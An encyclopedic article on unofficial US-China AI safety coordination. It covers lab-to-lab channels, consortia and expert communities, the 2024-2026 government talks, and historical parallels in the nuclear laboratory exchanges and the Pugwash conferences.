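# Unofficial channels for US-China AI safety coordination: laboratory partnerships, consortia and expert communities

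## The channels and the official talks around them

Unofficial channels for US-China AI safety coordination are contacts through which AI developers, researchers and policy specialists in the two countries work on the dangers of advanced AI outside formal diplomacy. These dangers include AI systems that escape their operators' control, and criminals or terrorists who use AI to mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons. American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable models, known as frontier models, so if only one country's developers take a precaution, much of the risk remains. The two governments have held only a few talks on AI since 2024.

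People have proposed, and partly tried, three kinds of unofficial channel. A lab-to-lab channel consists of direct dealings between two laboratories (organisations that develop advanced AI models, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek) in rival countries, with or without their governments' formal approval. A consortium is a standing body of companies or universities with members, rules and shared work. An expert community, which political scientists call an epistemic community, is a group of specialists in several countries who share a technical understanding of a problem and advise their governments on it. Laboratories can change how they test their own models without asking anyone abroad, while expert communities have to persuade the people who have models to change.

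Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I talks are between officials. In Track 1.5 talks, officials attend in a private capacity alongside academics, business people or retired officials. Track II talks include only non-officials. An expert community usually meets at Track II, or at Track 1.5 when a serving official joins. Two laboratories that swap test results don't fit well into any track, because they are hardly holding talks in the diplomatic sense.

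### What a channel can carry

A channel can carry five things, listed here from the least demanding to the most:

- **Information.** One side explains what it has found or how it works, for example which tests it runs to see whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. Either side can stop at any time.
- **A common statement.** Both sides put their names to the same text. They have to agree on the words, and on what the words mean in two languages.
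- **Parallel practice.** Each side adopts the same precaution separately, as when two companies both publish a safety framework, a policy on which risks they test for and what they will do when a model crosses a danger threshold. This is coordination: neither side opens its systems to the other, and each mostly has to take the other's word.
- **Joint testing.** Staff from both sides run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, on a shared model or on each other's. This is collaboration. Somebody has to grant access, and the results may expose abilities or weaknesses that the owner would rather keep private.
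- **Notice of incidents.** One side tells the other of a dangerous AI event through an agreed message. The sender admits a failure to a rival, probably before the facts are clear, and the receiver has to believe that the event was an accident and not an attack.

The order reflects difficulty, not value, and the two countries do not have to follow it. In September 2026 their governments announced a channel for incidents while an exchange of testing methods was still only a plan.

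### The organisations involved

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose AI division, Google DeepMind, is based in London. Meta and xAI also train large models. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou; Alibaba, the e-commerce group behind the Qwen models; Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi; and Zhipu, which has roots in Tsinghua University. Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute that trains its own models and studies their safety, so it can deal with both foreign developers and academics.

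China has no single government agency like the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. Its nearest equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which a group of Chinese institutions launched in Paris in February 2025, around the time of the AI summit there. CnAISDA is more a network than an agency, and the expertise stays with its members, which include Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a government-affiliated telecommunications research academy. So far it has mainly given foreign institutes a Chinese counterpart to talk to. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department.

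The World AI Cooperation Organization, by contrast, is a body for governments. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, with the city as its likely headquarters. Chinese officials present it as a way to give developing countries a say in how the world governs AI.

Two small organisations do much of the work of bringing people together. Concordia AI, in Beijing, advises on AI safety and writes in English about Chinese work on it. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises meetings between senior Western and Chinese scientists.

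### Open and closed models

Most leading Chinese models have been open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. The leading American developers mostly keep their models closed, so customers send requests to the company's servers and cannot download the parameters.

Chinese developers tend to release their models' weights and American developers tend to keep theirs closed, largely for commercial reasons. Chinese developers entered the market later, with little reputation abroad, and free weights won them users quickly. A foreign firm that would not send its data to a server in China can run a Chinese model on its own machines. Advanced chips are scarce in China, partly because of American export controls, and open weights let other companies supply some of the computing power needed to serve users. The Chinese government has also encouraged open-source development.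 American developers rely more on selling access to pay for training, and releasing the weights would give competitors their main asset. They also argue that closed models are safer because a company can watch for misuse and cut off the user. However, OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025, and Alibaba has kept some of its largest Qwen models closed.

An American laboratory can safety-test a Chinese open-weight model without asking, but a Chinese laboratory needs permission to examine a closed American one. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot recall the copies or switch them off, though a warning that the model is dangerous may help others defend themselves.

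### The official record, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The delegations were poorly matched, with American technical staff facing Chinese foreign-policy officials. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. The meeting ended without a joint statement.

Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' published accounts include this point. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), from Concordia AI's newsletter, credits the Geneva talks with producing that agreement and describes the period after Geneva as a two-year freeze in direct engagement on AI safety.

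The thaw came with President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. Neither government's official summary of the meeting explicitly mentioned technology competition, as the Washington think tank CSIS noted in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. On 19 May, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI but gave no agenda, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a fairly narrow aim, keeping powerful models from non-state actors, and thought talks could start within four to eight weeks.

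On 20 September, after meeting Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent told reporters that the dialogue had been established and that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) cites an unpromising precedent from 1999, when US officials could not get their Chinese counterparts to answer after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University was more hopeful. He argued that an alert system can start without strategic trust and needs only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable. This is a fair challenge to the idea that incident notices must come last, though it applies more to setting up a channel than to deciding to use it.

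Xi's visit to Washington that week turned the proposal into an agreement. The White House fact sheet provided for a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, which would next meet by November. It also provided for a bilateral channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that the terms did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. In *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), CBS News reported that both governments had confirmed the channel.

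On 10 November Bessent set out a fuller agenda. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Trump's position was less settled. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he feared losing the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

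Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, and accounts of what they agreed on AI differ. Xinhua published the official Chinese readout in English as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), and 杨 and 王 (2026) give a fuller Chinese version in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"). The larger American claims come from television interviews that Trump gave to NBC, relayed in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and that Bessent gave to CNBC, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

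| Reported outcome | Source of the report | Place in the Chinese readouts |
|---|---|---|
| An action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability" | Xinhua | Both versions, as an agreement |
| Coordination against AI safety risks, with AI always under human control | Xinhua | Both versions, as Xi's own view |
| More cooperation on "super intelligence" | 杨 and 王 | Chinese version only, as Trump's own view |
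| Some minimum guardrails for AI, not defined | Trump, in BigGo Finance | Absent |
| Human involvement in military decisions that use AI | Bessent, in AsiaOne | Absent |

The military understanding would be the most important of these, but the evidence for it is Bessent's account. In one interview he first said that humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that the rule covered only major military operations. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

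An omission from a Chinese readout does not prove that Xi refused, because readouts are selective. Xinhua's English version even leaves out Trump's friendly remark about super intelligence. Still, the Chinese readouts omit the military understanding reported from Shenzhen, whereas both governments' accounts included the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. The Chinese readouts also contain nothing about the incident channel or a session of the dialogue, which was due to meet by that month. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two presidents expected to meet again in Miami in December.

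### The case for unofficial channels, and the case against

The argument for going around this process starts with expertise. The people who best understand how a frontier model behaves work for the company that trained it, or in a handful of universities and institutes. Officials have to rely on their knowledge, and the delegations in Geneva were mismatched because only one side brought it. Lim and Kok list the absence of the private sector among the weaknesses of the 2026 alert system. In many incidents a company would be the first to notice the problem, and an official channel could carry the warning only after the company had told its own government.

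The other advantage of unofficial channels is continuity, as researchers could go on meeting when official talks on AI stopped for two years after a single session. Non-officials could also begin some of the work that Chinese specialists want from the official dialogue. According to a May 2026 summary in Concordia AI's newsletter, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping cooperation framework unrealistic and preferred narrow tasks such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint or parallel exercises, and agreement on terminology. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University said China would exchange evaluation methods and incident reports on equal terms, but would not accept a place in risk frameworks that the United States had defined alone. A test that scientists from both countries write together is more likely to meet that condition than one that an American agency writes and exports.

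Unofficial channels, however, cannot bind anyone. A scientist who signs a statement does not commit an employer, and a company cannot commit its government. Governments can also shut a channel down by refusing visas or changing the rules on what companies may share. Commercial pressure also weakens these channels. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, expects companies on both sides to keep pressing for an advantage whatever the governments set up. These weaknesses are real, but the contrast with official channels is easy to overstate, since the calls that went unanswered in 1999 were official.

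Critics also worry about stalling. Talks require little effort, and a company or government can point to them as proof of responsibility while changing nothing. Each country has grounds to suspect the other of this. An American sceptic may think that Chinese participants want to buy time to catch up. A Chinese sceptic can point to a September 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown on safety grounds and also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world. In Beijing, that can look like a plan to halt the race while America is ahead.

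The hardest objection to answer is that participants may use a safety channel to gather information. On 8 September 2026, less than two weeks before the New York talks, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of malicious campaigns of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Any serious lab-to-lab channel would need those three. China called the accusation groundless. Chinese law obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work, and several American developers hold defence contracts, so neither side can assume that what it tells a foreign laboratory will stay there. The risk depends on what they share. A published test method would tell a rival little new, but joint testing of an unreleased model could show it what the model can do and how to get past its safeguards.

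## Exchanges between nuclear weapons laboratories

The phrase "lab-to-lab" comes from two programmes of the 1990s in which American nuclear weapons laboratories dealt directly with their counterparts in Russia and China. The Russian programme produced hundreds of joint scientific papers and better protection for uranium and plutonium, and parts of it lasted into the 2000s. The Chinese programme consisted of a few years of workshops and one large demonstration before allegations of espionage ended it in 1999. Both had government approval, but the Russian programme grew out of a private project that neither government had fully authorised.

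### Seismic stations around the test sites

In early 1986 the Soviet Union was observing a moratorium on nuclear tests. The Reagan administration refused to join, calling it propaganda that nobody could verify. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, thought that private scientists could verify it, because seismometers near a test site can detect even small underground explosions. Cochran (2026) recalled in *Thomas C. Cochran Oral History* that he first considered placing stations around the Nevada Test Site, but realised that nobody would fund a project that seemed to favour the Soviet Union. He therefore proposed stations in both countries.

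Cochran drafted identical letters to the two leaders, but the attempt ended when a Soviet diplomat in Washington insisted that the letters include a call for America to stop testing. Scientists then took the idea to Moscow. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, met Yevgeny Velikhov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, who agreed to host a workshop in May 1986.

Before the workshop, Cochran and NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, briefed the State Department. The deputy secretary, John Whitehead, sent DeWind a short letter that neither endorsed nor opposed the project, and they took this as permission to proceed. In Moscow, DeWind and Velikhov signed an agreement between NRDC and the academy. Velikhov did not have the permissions he needed and, according to Cochran, never got them. Christopher Paine, then a congressional aide who later worked for NRDC, likewise recalls in *Christopher Paine Oral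 History* that Velikhov had not cleared the agreement with Mikhail Gorbachev or the Politburo.

Three foundations gave half a million dollars each, and more money followed. On 3 July Cochran's team arrived in Moscow with 20 tons of equipment and learned that they could not go to the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Cochran and Velikhov got round the refusal by signing a memorandum in which they agreed that the research could succeed without recording any nuclear tests. This was a smaller concession than it looked, because the Soviet Union was not testing at the time and the scientists could still find out how well their instruments worked in Kazakhstan.

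The team set up temporary instruments at Karkaralinsk, about 180 kilometres from the test site. A group from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California helped choose the sites for three long-term stations and ran the programme for four or five years. The Americans also placed stations on private and public land around the Nevada site, but Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, resisted letting Soviet scientists visit them. Scientists set off chemical explosions in both countries to check how sensitive the instruments were.

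In 1986, when the House of Representatives voted on a measure to stop funding nuclear tests above one kiloton, Paine put up a display about the stations in the lobby that members crossed on their way to vote. The measure passed the House but not the Senate. According to Paine, the pressure still pushed Reagan into a staged return to negotiations on a test ban, though Paine had campaigned for the measure and is not a neutral judge of its effect. Because of the stations, American officials could no longer claim that Moscow would never allow monitoring on its soil.

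### The Joint Verification Experiment

The staged negotiations began with an older agreement, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet specialists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. They compared seismic measurement, which estimates the size of an explosion from vibrations at a distance, with hydrodynamic measurement, which follows the shock wave through the rock close to the explosion and so requires the foreign team to work at the test site. According to Paine, the seismic estimates turned out better, although supporters of the hydrodynamic method had considered it more accurate.

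The two governments ran this experiment themselves. Paine thinks they did so partly to take the subject away from private groups, and that the two weapons establishments wanted to keep testing under mutual supervision. His interviewer, Jeffrey Hughes, put more weight on the personal contacts. Viktor Mikhailov, a Soviet weapons scientist who had attended the 1986 workshop without speaking, worked alongside his American peers in 1988 and became Russia's minister of atomic energy in 1992. The two readings are compatible. The experiment may well have delayed a full test ban, but because of it, scientists at the nuclear weapons laboratories already knew people on the other side when the Soviet Union collapsed.

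### Working with Russia after 1991

After the Soviet collapse, American officials feared that unpaid Russian weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad and that thieves would take uranium or plutonium. The United States set up the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, usually called Nunn-Lugar after its two Senate sponsors, to help the former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons.

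Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, first visited Russia's two main nuclear weapons laboratories in 1992, as Hecker (2026) recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. They were VNIIEF at Sarov, where Soviet scientists had developed their first atomic bomb, and VNIITF in the Urals. Yulii Khariton, who had been scientific director at Sarov for almost 50 years, was the first to greet him there. In 1989 Khariton had opposed an NRDC experiment to detect a warhead on a Soviet ship because he feared it would reveal secrets.

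Less than a year after the Soviet collapse, a group of Russian scientists took a paid US contract to write a 2,000-page history of 715 Soviet nuclear tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Paid Russian Scientists to Write Soviet Arms History*. In 1993 scientists from Sarov and Los Alamos signed contracts for joint research. Their work in high-energy-density physics, the study of matter under extreme pressure and heat, led to more than 400 papers, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Science Collaboration*. The two governments at first approved only a narrow range of subjects, then widened it in 1996 through the Reis-Ryabev protocol.

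Work on securing nuclear material, known as material protection, control and accounting, followed the joint science. It uses fences, locks and sensors to keep intruders out, and measurements and records to detect missing material. A government-to-government effort in this field had started slowly, but the scientists already knew and trusted one another. In June 1994 Hecker signed a first security contract with VNIITF, and another that year with the Kurchatov Institute, a research centre in Moscow. Charles Curtis, the new under secretary of energy, supported this direct approach.

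Two early projects helped the programme grow, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Materials*. The Kurchatov Institute improved the protection of a single building, Building 116. VNIIEF built a model security system and in spring 1995 showed it to staff from a broad range of Russian nuclear facilities. Seeing equipment that Russian engineers had assembled was probably more persuasive than advice from American visitors.

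The laboratory programme was only partly responsible for the larger results of this period. Nunn-Lugar as a whole deactivated more than 7,600 strategic warheads, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor, a trade newsletter. Under a separate 1993 agreement, the United States bought 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from Russian weapons for about $12 billion. Russia diluted the uranium, and power stations used it as fuel. Mikhailov, the Russian counterpart of the American physicist who had proposed the purchase, had met Americans in 1986 and 1988. Those meetings may have made the deal easier, but Russia also badly needed the money.

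The cooperation ended in stages. The two governments signed an agreement on the safety and security of warheads in 1994 and extended it in 2000, but it expired in 2005 (Pregenzer, 2011, *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations*). American and Russian engineers had been developing a way to monitor warheads in storage and in transit under the agreement, and that project stopped in December 2008, just before a planned full test. The uranium deliveries ended in 2013. Most of what remained stopped after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

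### The exchange with China

Contacts between Los Alamos and China began with civilian science. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, visited the laboratory in July 1978 with a delegation of Chinese scientists. He already knew the Los Alamos physicist Ray Nix from a research group in Copenhagen in 1964. Yang also had little-known ties to China's nuclear weapons programme, and over the next decade he arranged visits in both directions. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, toured the Lop Nur test site in the early 1980s and took home rock samples for his former colleagues to analyse.

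Five more Americans went to Lop Nur in June 1990. According to Hecker, only two were full nuclear weapons scientists, as the Chinese knew, and the other three had links to American intelligence analysis. According to AFSA, the American diplomats' association, what the visitors learned about the geology and depth of the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the size of China's tests more precisely. The United States was therefore gathering information through these exchanges years before American politicians accused China of doing the same.

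The formal programme took about a year to arrange:

- **February 1994.** Yang brought a high-ranking Chinese delegation to Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three American nuclear weapons laboratories. It included Hu Side, who soon became head of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons.
- **June 1994.** Hecker, who had seen lax security at a civilian nuclear institute near Beijing, presented Curtis with a proposal for cooperation.
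- **July 1994.** Robert Einhorn, a deputy assistant secretary of state, sent the Energy Department a letter authorising contacts.
- **October 1994.** Hecker and four colleagues visited the academy's main site at Mianyang. China tested a nuclear device at Lop Nur the same week, and he did not know.
- **January 1995.** The three American directors formally proposed joint work, and the academy accepted.

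Yang had advised Hecker that if he came as a scientist, he could deal with Hu directly, but if he came as an official, he would have to go through the military commission in Beijing that oversaw the academy. Yang said there should be "no mixing" of the two.

Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments, the White House and the arms control agency supervised the US-China lab-to-lab exchange. They limited it to the protection of nuclear material, treaty monitoring, related atmospheric science and, later, export controls. Hecker had wanted to begin with basic science, as in Russia, and found the bureaucracy "stifling". Nancy Prindle, who managed the China work at Sandia, took a more favourable view of the oversight in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998). She described the exchange as unofficial, since no officials took part in the cooperation itself, but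 said that close government supervision gave it authority.

Each country paid its own costs. At its peak, the American budget covered the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each of the three nuclear weapons laboratories, according to Marco Di Capua, a Livermore physicist responsible for Chinese affairs. His account is a chapter in Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), *The Cox Committee Report*, a critique that Stanford University published. The precautions were elaborate for such a small programme. Livermore checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors and kept them out of classified work areas, except for courtesy calls on the director. Americans who went to China travelled as a group, brought their own interpreters and spoke only English, even if they knew Chinese. Counterintelligence staff briefed them before the trip and questioned them when they returned.

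The first joint workshops took place in 1996. At a workshop in Beijing in August 1997, scientists from Sandia and Los Alamos explained how American experts help their government control nuclear exports. Eighteen people travelled 28 hours from Mianyang to attend. China issued new export regulations the same week, so the workshop cannot have prompted them. But Chinese weapons scientists left with a clearer idea of how they might help enforce such rules, and one told the Americans that "the government has to listen to us".

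Some proposals failed. In 1996 the Americans suggested that both countries analyse seismic signals from mines, to help monitoring stations tell mining blasts from nuclear tests. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had run China's nuclear tests, declined because the data might help outsiders work out how large those tests had been.

The main achievement was a demonstration of nuclear material protection at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian centre about 45 kilometres from Beijing. Di Capua says it opened on 21 July 1998. Hecker remembers June, but Prindle, writing shortly beforehand, also expected July. The Chinese supplied the building, the fence, the nuclear material and the instruments for measuring it. The Americans supplied most of the rest, including motion detectors, card readers, hand-shape scanners, radiation detectors and a bar-code inventory, as Busch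 (2002) describes in *China's Fissile Material Protection, Control, and Accounting*. Scientists from the Chinese academy and the three American nuclear weapons laboratories also wrote a primer on material protection in Chinese and English.

In late 1998 the two sides agreed on possible next steps. They wanted to use one of the techniques at a Chinese fuel plant and to rehearse an inspection under the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which both countries had signed in 1996. They also planned work on seismic monitoring with the institute that had declined two years earlier. This suggests trust was growing, although there was no time to show it in practice.

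### The Cox Report

In June 1998 the House of Representatives began the investigation that ended the exchange. It set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to find out whether American companies had given China missile technology when they used Chinese rockets to launch satellites. In October the committee extended its inquiry to the nuclear weapons laboratories. A Chinese informant had approached the CIA in Taiwan in 1995 with documents showing that China had detailed information about the W-88, an advanced American warhead.

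The committee completed a classified report on 3 January 1999, and its main conclusions soon reached the press. On 6 March the *New York Times* reported that China had stolen nuclear secrets from Los Alamos. Two days later the government announced the dismissal of Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, and he eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. The public version of the Cox Report appeared on 25 May.

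By then the Chinese had begun to withdraw. In February the Northwest Institute postponed the seismic work, and the atomic energy institute postponed a visit by American officials. China's chief arms control diplomat then cancelled a trip to Sandia because he thought his presence would inflame feelings further. The Chinese government broke off contact with the American nuclear weapons laboratories, while Congress and American agencies discouraged the laboratories' scientists from seeking it.

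Cox's committee argued that the exchange helped Chinese intelligence even if nobody discussed secrets in the meetings, because visits and conferences let Chinese scientists meet Americans informally and identify people worth targeting. The committee also complained that the government had never properly weighed the risks of such contacts against their benefits. Di Capua (1999), in *The Cox Report and the US - China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program*, quotes these passages and replies that the committee ignored the precautions. However, he lists targeting among the risks that the organisers recognised from the start, so the disagreement was over whether the precautions worked.

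No public evidence shows that the exchange leaked weapons secrets. The informant came forward in 1995, when the formal programme had barely begun, and according to Busch, investigators cleared the programme of any part in the espionage. The earlier, looser visits are harder to judge. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, reporting to the director of central intelligence in April 1999, concluded that China had obtained classified information by espionage and had probably used it to guide its own designs. The panel could not separate what China learned by spying from what it learned through scientific contacts, publications and its own research. But it said that contacts between the laboratories could be valuable for nuclear safety and recommended a separate assessment of them. Hecker says that Congress and the government ignored this advice.

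### Why the exchange never restarted

In January 2004 Hu told Hecker that he would like to resume cooperation. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's nuclear weapons research, first wanted a letter from the Energy Department stating that the earlier exchange had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, the American official in charge of the nuclear weapons laboratories, could persuade his colleagues to accept the word "legal" but not "beneficial". He gave up after several attempts in 2005 and 2006.

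The wording mattered to the Chinese because the Cox Report had hurt them too. Hu said that many people in China had believed the allegations, and that even friends and relatives of the country's nuclear pioneers had doubted that the pioneers had done the work themselves. Barack Obama said as a candidate in 2008 that he supported resuming the exchanges, but his administration did not send the letter either.

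Civilian cooperation did recover. The two countries held another demonstration of nuclear material security in Beijing in 2005, this time without China's weapons scientists in a leading role. Before the 2008 Olympics they improved protection for radioactive material at several sites near the venues. In January 2011 they agreed to build a nuclear security training centre in Beijing, which opened in March 2016. Hecker, who had moved to Stanford University, also organised workshops there and in Beijing that Chinese weapons scientists attended. He believes some of the improved security practices reached China's military sites through the civilian institutes, though the Americans could no longer visit those sites to check.

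China's nuclear weapons scientists meanwhile continued to work with Russia, as they had since 1992. In June 2020 the head of the Chinese academy was still writing to the two Russian institutes about their long cooperation. Ending the American exchange therefore did not isolate the Chinese programme, but it removed one of the few ways the United States had to learn about it.

### How far the analogy with AI goes

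The Chinese exchange resembles the present situation more closely than the Russian programme does. People who propose a lab-to-lab channel for AI usually look to the latter because it achieved the most.

| | Russian programme | Chinese exchange | American and Chinese AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | The United States paid for much of the work | Each side paid its own costs | Each company pays its own costs and competes for customers |
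| Position of the partner | In financial crisis | Stable but less experienced | Broadly similar in strength |
| What needs protecting | Uranium, plutonium and warheads | Uranium and plutonium | Model weights and research methods |
| Government role | Both governments approved and widened the work | Officials set the topics and supervised closely | Governments can restrict what companies share |

Russian institutes had a strong reason to let Americans in because their staff needed the money. DeepSeek does not need OpenAI to pay its researchers, so an exchange between AI companies would have to offer each side something else, such as warning of a danger it had missed in its own models. Such an exchange need not cost much. The Chinese exchange did useful work with very few people, but it also had few defenders when the scandal broke.

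Nuclear material is also easier to account for than software. Staff can measure how much uranium enters and leaves a vault and compare the difference with what is inside. If the amounts differ by more than measurement error, some uranium may be missing. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft. Nuclear facilities also control who gets in and record what they do, and AI companies can do the same. Even then, a foreign inspector could not confirm that no other copy existed. Guarding the weights also does not help with open-weight models or prevent distillation.

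AI companies face commercial rivalry, which Los Alamos never did. A nuclear weapons laboratory has no customers to lose, and its government can order it to cooperate. An AI company that helps a competitor make a safer model may also help it sell that model. Safety knowledge is also harder to separate from secrets in AI. American scientists could teach the Chinese how to guard plutonium without explaining how to design a warhead, but a discussion of how to test an AI model for a dangerous ability can easily turn into one about how the model acquired it.

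This problem is worse if Hecker is right about what China wanted. He argues that Chinese visitors cared less about particular weapons data than about how American institutions trained people and organised research, because that knowledge stays useful for longer. He makes this argument to rebut the belief that China built its arsenal mainly by theft, and he still thinks the exchange was right. An AI company could draw the opposite lesson, because its way of running experiments is part of its commercial advantage and a visitor might learn a good deal about it without seeing any secret documents.

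The seismic stations are a better model for private groups. Cochran's team had foundation money, a partner abroad, Velikhov, who was willing to take risks, and a State Department that did not object. They could also take useful measurements without entering the test site. Researchers who test open-weight models are in a similar position. But Velikhov could take his risks because Gorbachev wanted to show that the Soviet Union was opening up, and a Chinese scientist who signed an agreement before getting permission might not have the same protection.

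An AI exchange would also begin under the kind of suspicion that ended the exchange with Chinese nuclear laboratories. American agencies have already accused several leading Chinese developers of distillation, and Hecker compares a recent congressional report on Chinese access to Energy Department research with the Cox Report. Careful rules about visitors and topics would protect a company's secrets, but such rules did not save the nuclear exchange in 1999. Only the contacts with civilian institutes and universities recovered. This is a reason to involve universities and independent institutes in an AI exchange from the start, so that some work can continue if the companies have to stop.

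## Scientists' meetings from Pugwash to the International Dialogues on AI Safety

Scientists from rival countries have also tried to influence their governments by meeting abroad, agreeing on how to analyse a common danger and taking the analysis home. The best-known example is the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which began in 1957 and often receive credit for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Since 2023 senior Chinese and Western AI scientists have held five similar meetings, called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Supporters compare them with Pugwash, though the evidence that Pugwash changed policy is weaker than its reputation suggests.

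### How an expert community influences governments

Political scientists define an expert community as people, possibly from several professions, who share technical knowledge, values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy that they want governments to adopt. Physicists as a whole are not such a community because they do not all want the same policy, and a pressure group that agrees on a policy is not one if it lacks expertise.

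Emanuel Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) used this idea to explain how the United States and the Soviet Union came to limit their defences against nuclear missiles. No leader had experienced a war between two nuclear powers, so leaders' expectations of one came from experts' theories and models. In the 1950s and 1960s, a group of American scientists and strategists developed the theory of arms control, which holds that enemies can make war less likely by agreeing to limit certain weapons. The American government based its negotiations with Moscow on this theory. The ideas spread to the Soviet Union, and the two governments wrote them into the 1972 treaty.

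In this account, the theory began with a national group and then spread through contacts abroad. Adler also found that the group did not have to agree on everything. Its several factions had enough in common to stand together against rival schools of thought. Some members had access to the president. Jerome Wiesner, for example, sat on Dwight Eisenhower's science advisory committee. He had earlier directed the staff of a government study that convinced him no defence could protect the American people in a global nuclear war.

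### Pugwash and missile defence

In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to discuss the danger of nuclear weapons. The businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the first conference, in the Nova Scotia village of Pugwash. At the time Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to talk about nuclear policy, according to Rani's case study of unofficial diplomacy, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*.

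An anti-ballistic missile intercepts incoming nuclear missiles. Many American scientists had concluded that large anti-ballistic missile systems would make both countries less safe, even though they seemed purely defensive. If one country could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would probably build more until it could overwhelm the defence, which would speed up the arms race. Missile defence could also make a crisis more dangerous by giving each side a reason to attack first. The country that struck first would destroy part of its enemy's arsenal, and its interceptors would then have to stop only a weakened retaliation.

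This way of thinking was unfamiliar in Moscow, where the armed forces still planned to strike first if an American attack seemed near. Two American scientists found the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation deeply sceptical in January 1964, but more sympathetic later that year, after more informal meetings with Americans. Von Hippel, in *Arms control physics*, credits Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, with later helping to persuade the Soviet government.

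Much of the persuasion happened outside the main Pugwash conferences. At the Moscow conference of 1960, participants proposed a smaller Soviet-American study group on arms control, and Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led its American side from 1962 to 1975. In *Communicators in the Cold War*, Kubbig (1996) credits Pugwash and the Doty group jointly with a radical change in the Soviet position, and thinks the large conferences alone could not have achieved this. He attributes their success to good timing, lasting networks and a deliberate search for shared interests.

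Soviet participants had personal and institutional ties to the leadership, including Leonid Brezhnev. Their government also watched the meetings closely, at first because it hoped to use them for propaganda. When a leading Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official disagreed about missile defence at a 1967 conference, political leaders noticed. Soviet officials attended a meeting of the study group that December. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country only two missile defence sites, so neither could protect its whole territory. It lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

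### How much the scientists caused

American scientists almost certainly changed the minds of some Soviet scientists. In the 1980s a committee of Soviet scientists said so in a letter to the Federation of American Scientists, according to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*. They asked whether the Americans still held the same view.

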